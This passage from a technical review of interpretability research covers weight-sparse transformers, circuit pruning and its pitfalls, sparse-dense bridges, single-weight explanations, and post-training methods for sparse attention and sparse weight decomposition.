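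Some nodes also changed their function when the rest of the model was switched off. One node's value depended on the gender of the first name in the sentence, but only in the pruned model. In another circuit, a head attended equally to every token in the pruned model but strongly to the name in the intact model.

The clearest failure involved sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every sentence in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun either by matching it to the first name, which is the correct method, or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. The intact model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those found a circuit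 that used the second method and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences.

These results don't apply directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori came to think averages might have given more faithful ones, though these might have needed about 100 more nodes for the simplest pronoun task. The rescaling steps also helped the pruned circuits by amplifying what was left. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the intact model, the circuits had to be much larger.

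Drori concludes that the search is flawed, not that sparse training is. The same flaw makes the sixteenfold gap harder to interpret. The gap is between the smallest networks a search can assemble from each model, and these may differ from the parts each model uses. The bracket circuit is less open to this objection because the full model made the errors predicted from the circuit.

### What sparse training costs

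Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that scattered zeros do little to speed up computation on current chips. Gao and colleagues don't expect models with unstructured sparsity to ever match dense models in efficiency, even on specialized hardware. In a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost" and treats having to train new models as a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

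With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because each neuron had fewer connections and there were more possible ways to arrange them. More training text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

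Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that this was still difficult a year later. The experiment therefore shows how sparsity affects simple behaviours in small models, but not whether long reasoning would also fit into small circuits.

### Bridges to ordinary models

A circuit in a model trained to be sparse may have no counterpart in an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them before each attention and feedforward layer. One half of each bridge translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and the other half translates from sparse to dense.

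Even if the translations are accurate, the two models could use similar activations differently, so training also runs hybrids of them. In one kind, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model finishes. The other kind starts with the sparse model and finishes with the dense one. In both, training pushes the hybrid's final probabilities towards those of the dense model.

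Researchers can then change a single node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. Gao and colleagues did this with a channel that records whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. They gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quote and changed the channel as if the quote had been single. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line such as "while True" needs a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

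Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They show that the sparse model's channel corresponds to a direction in the dense model that influences the answer. But such a direction can involve every entry of the residual stream, so finding one doesn't localize the behaviour to a few of the dense model's neurons or weights. Changing the answer by intervening at one place in a model is also weak evidence that the model normally computes the answer there. Leo Gao suggests bridging only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, which would avoid building a sparse copy of everything the model can do.

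### Explaining one weight at a time

Most circuit studies start with a task and look for the parts of the model that perform it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started with single feedforward weights and looked for where each one matters in the training text. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for these places, such as "the current token is a number".

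To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then did the reverse. Suppose the rule is "on numbers", and removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only on numbers reduces that increase to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90 percent of the effect. If keeping it everywhere except on numbers leaves an increase of 0.0009, the opposite recovers only 10 percent. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75 percent, its opposite recovered at most 25 percent, and it applied to no more than half of all tokens. The last condition excludes rules like "always".

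The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed on new text. The stricter test required reliably good results over ten separate samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because both were trained on the same stories. Under the stricter test, the share of weights that could be explained was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The dense models had very few weights with effects that large, as one would expect if they spread each job over more weights.

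Even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Some may have a clear function that a rule about nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as trivially explained, and so conclude that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation. That is true, but the zero weights do nothing, so explaining them doesn't help us understand what the model does.

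The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, but they can still show detail that a description of the whole neuron misses. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model can fairly be described as detecting numbers, yet some of its nine input weights matter for single-digit numbers and others for numbers with two or three digits.

### Adding sparsity after training

Training a sparse model from scratch is expensive, so other researchers have tried to make existing models sparser. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention. An ordinary softmax always gives every earlier token at least a little weight. They added a gate to each link between two tokens:

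output at position i = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the usual attention weight and vⱼ is the value. The gate gᵢⱼ is 1 with a probability that depends on the query and key, and 0 otherwise. Further training minimized the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss close to its original value. Whenever the loss rose above a set limit, the method put less emphasis on closing gates.

In GPT-2, 0.22 percent of the links stayed open, and the loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. On average, a head used fewer than ten links in a text of 64 tokens. In OLMo-7B, 0.44 percent of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

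The circuits became smaller too. Draye and colleagues tested GPT-2 on repeating a sequence of letters. Accounting for 90 percent of the preference for the right letter took 61 of the 144 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. On other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The reduction in heads is better evidence, because a model with hundreds of times fewer open links will almost inevitably have fewer links in its circuits.

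This experiment used a much larger model than Gao and colleagues' did, with little loss of performance. It also shows why one shouldn't infer an ordinary model's structure from its sparse version. The original GPT-2 spread the copying over many heads, and further training concentrated it in a few. The 9 heads therefore show how the retrained model copies, not how the original did, and a similar limit applies to the heads that survive pruning with retraining.

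Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried to keep the original computation and write it in sparser units. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, chosen to minimize the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the matrix's inputs h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. It is a rank-one piece like those in the parameter decomposition described earlier, but with few connections and no second network to estimate its importance.

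Replacing one feedforward matrix at a time produced circuits that needed fewer connections than those built from transcoders at the same accuracy, in models up to Qwen3.5-27B. The rest of the model stayed intact, so each circuit localizes only what the replaced matrix contributes.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2 with sparse decompositions. Small errors added up, giving a loss of 3.90, but adjusting the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it used 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million in total for the decomposition. However, the comparison model was only about 68 percent sparse, while Gao and colleagues trained models with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand. The adjustment also trained the decomposed model to predict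 text instead of matching the original GPT-2, so it may no longer compute everything in the same way.

As a control, Yan and colleagues factored a GPT-2 matrix exactly into two dense matrices. The resulting circuits needed more connections than the sparse ones, so they conclude that the sparse structure matters, not just the factoring. But each dense unit has 3,840 connections, so comparing circuits by their number of connections heavily favours the sparse ones.

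### Two readings of the sixteenfold gap

The gap between sparse and dense models may mean that sparsity helps localize behaviour. Draye and colleagues' results support this, since the same model needed fewer heads after they made its attention sparse. The benefit seems to depend on training under a sparsity constraint. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image model made its weights more modular (easier to divide into loosely connected groups) but not its computation.

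A weight-sparse model has many more neurons than a dense model with the same loss, so each neuron could have a narrower role because of the model's width rather than its sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) controlled for width in a small model with sparse activations instead of sparse weights, where only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active on a token. A language model described what activated each neuron, then used the description to tell passages that activated it from passages that didn't. It was right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model, 67 percent for a dense model of the same width, and 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50 percent. Width therefore explained little of the difference, at least for this kind of sparsity and a model trained only on children's stories.

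Dense models had far larger circuits than sparse models for the same tasks, which may also mean that ordinary models are less localized than pruning suggests. If pruning worked because each behaviour already depended on a small part of the model, training for sparsity should have shrunk the circuits only slightly. Pruning can also work when many components each contribute a little to a behaviour and the remaining ones are enough to produce it.

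Both readings can be true, and the second is more damaging to the argument from sparsity. But it applies most clearly to neurons and single weights, the units Gao and colleagues used to measure their circuits. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. The sparse layer used only eight neurons per token, but a search through the dense copy's neurons would have found the same computation spread across many of them.
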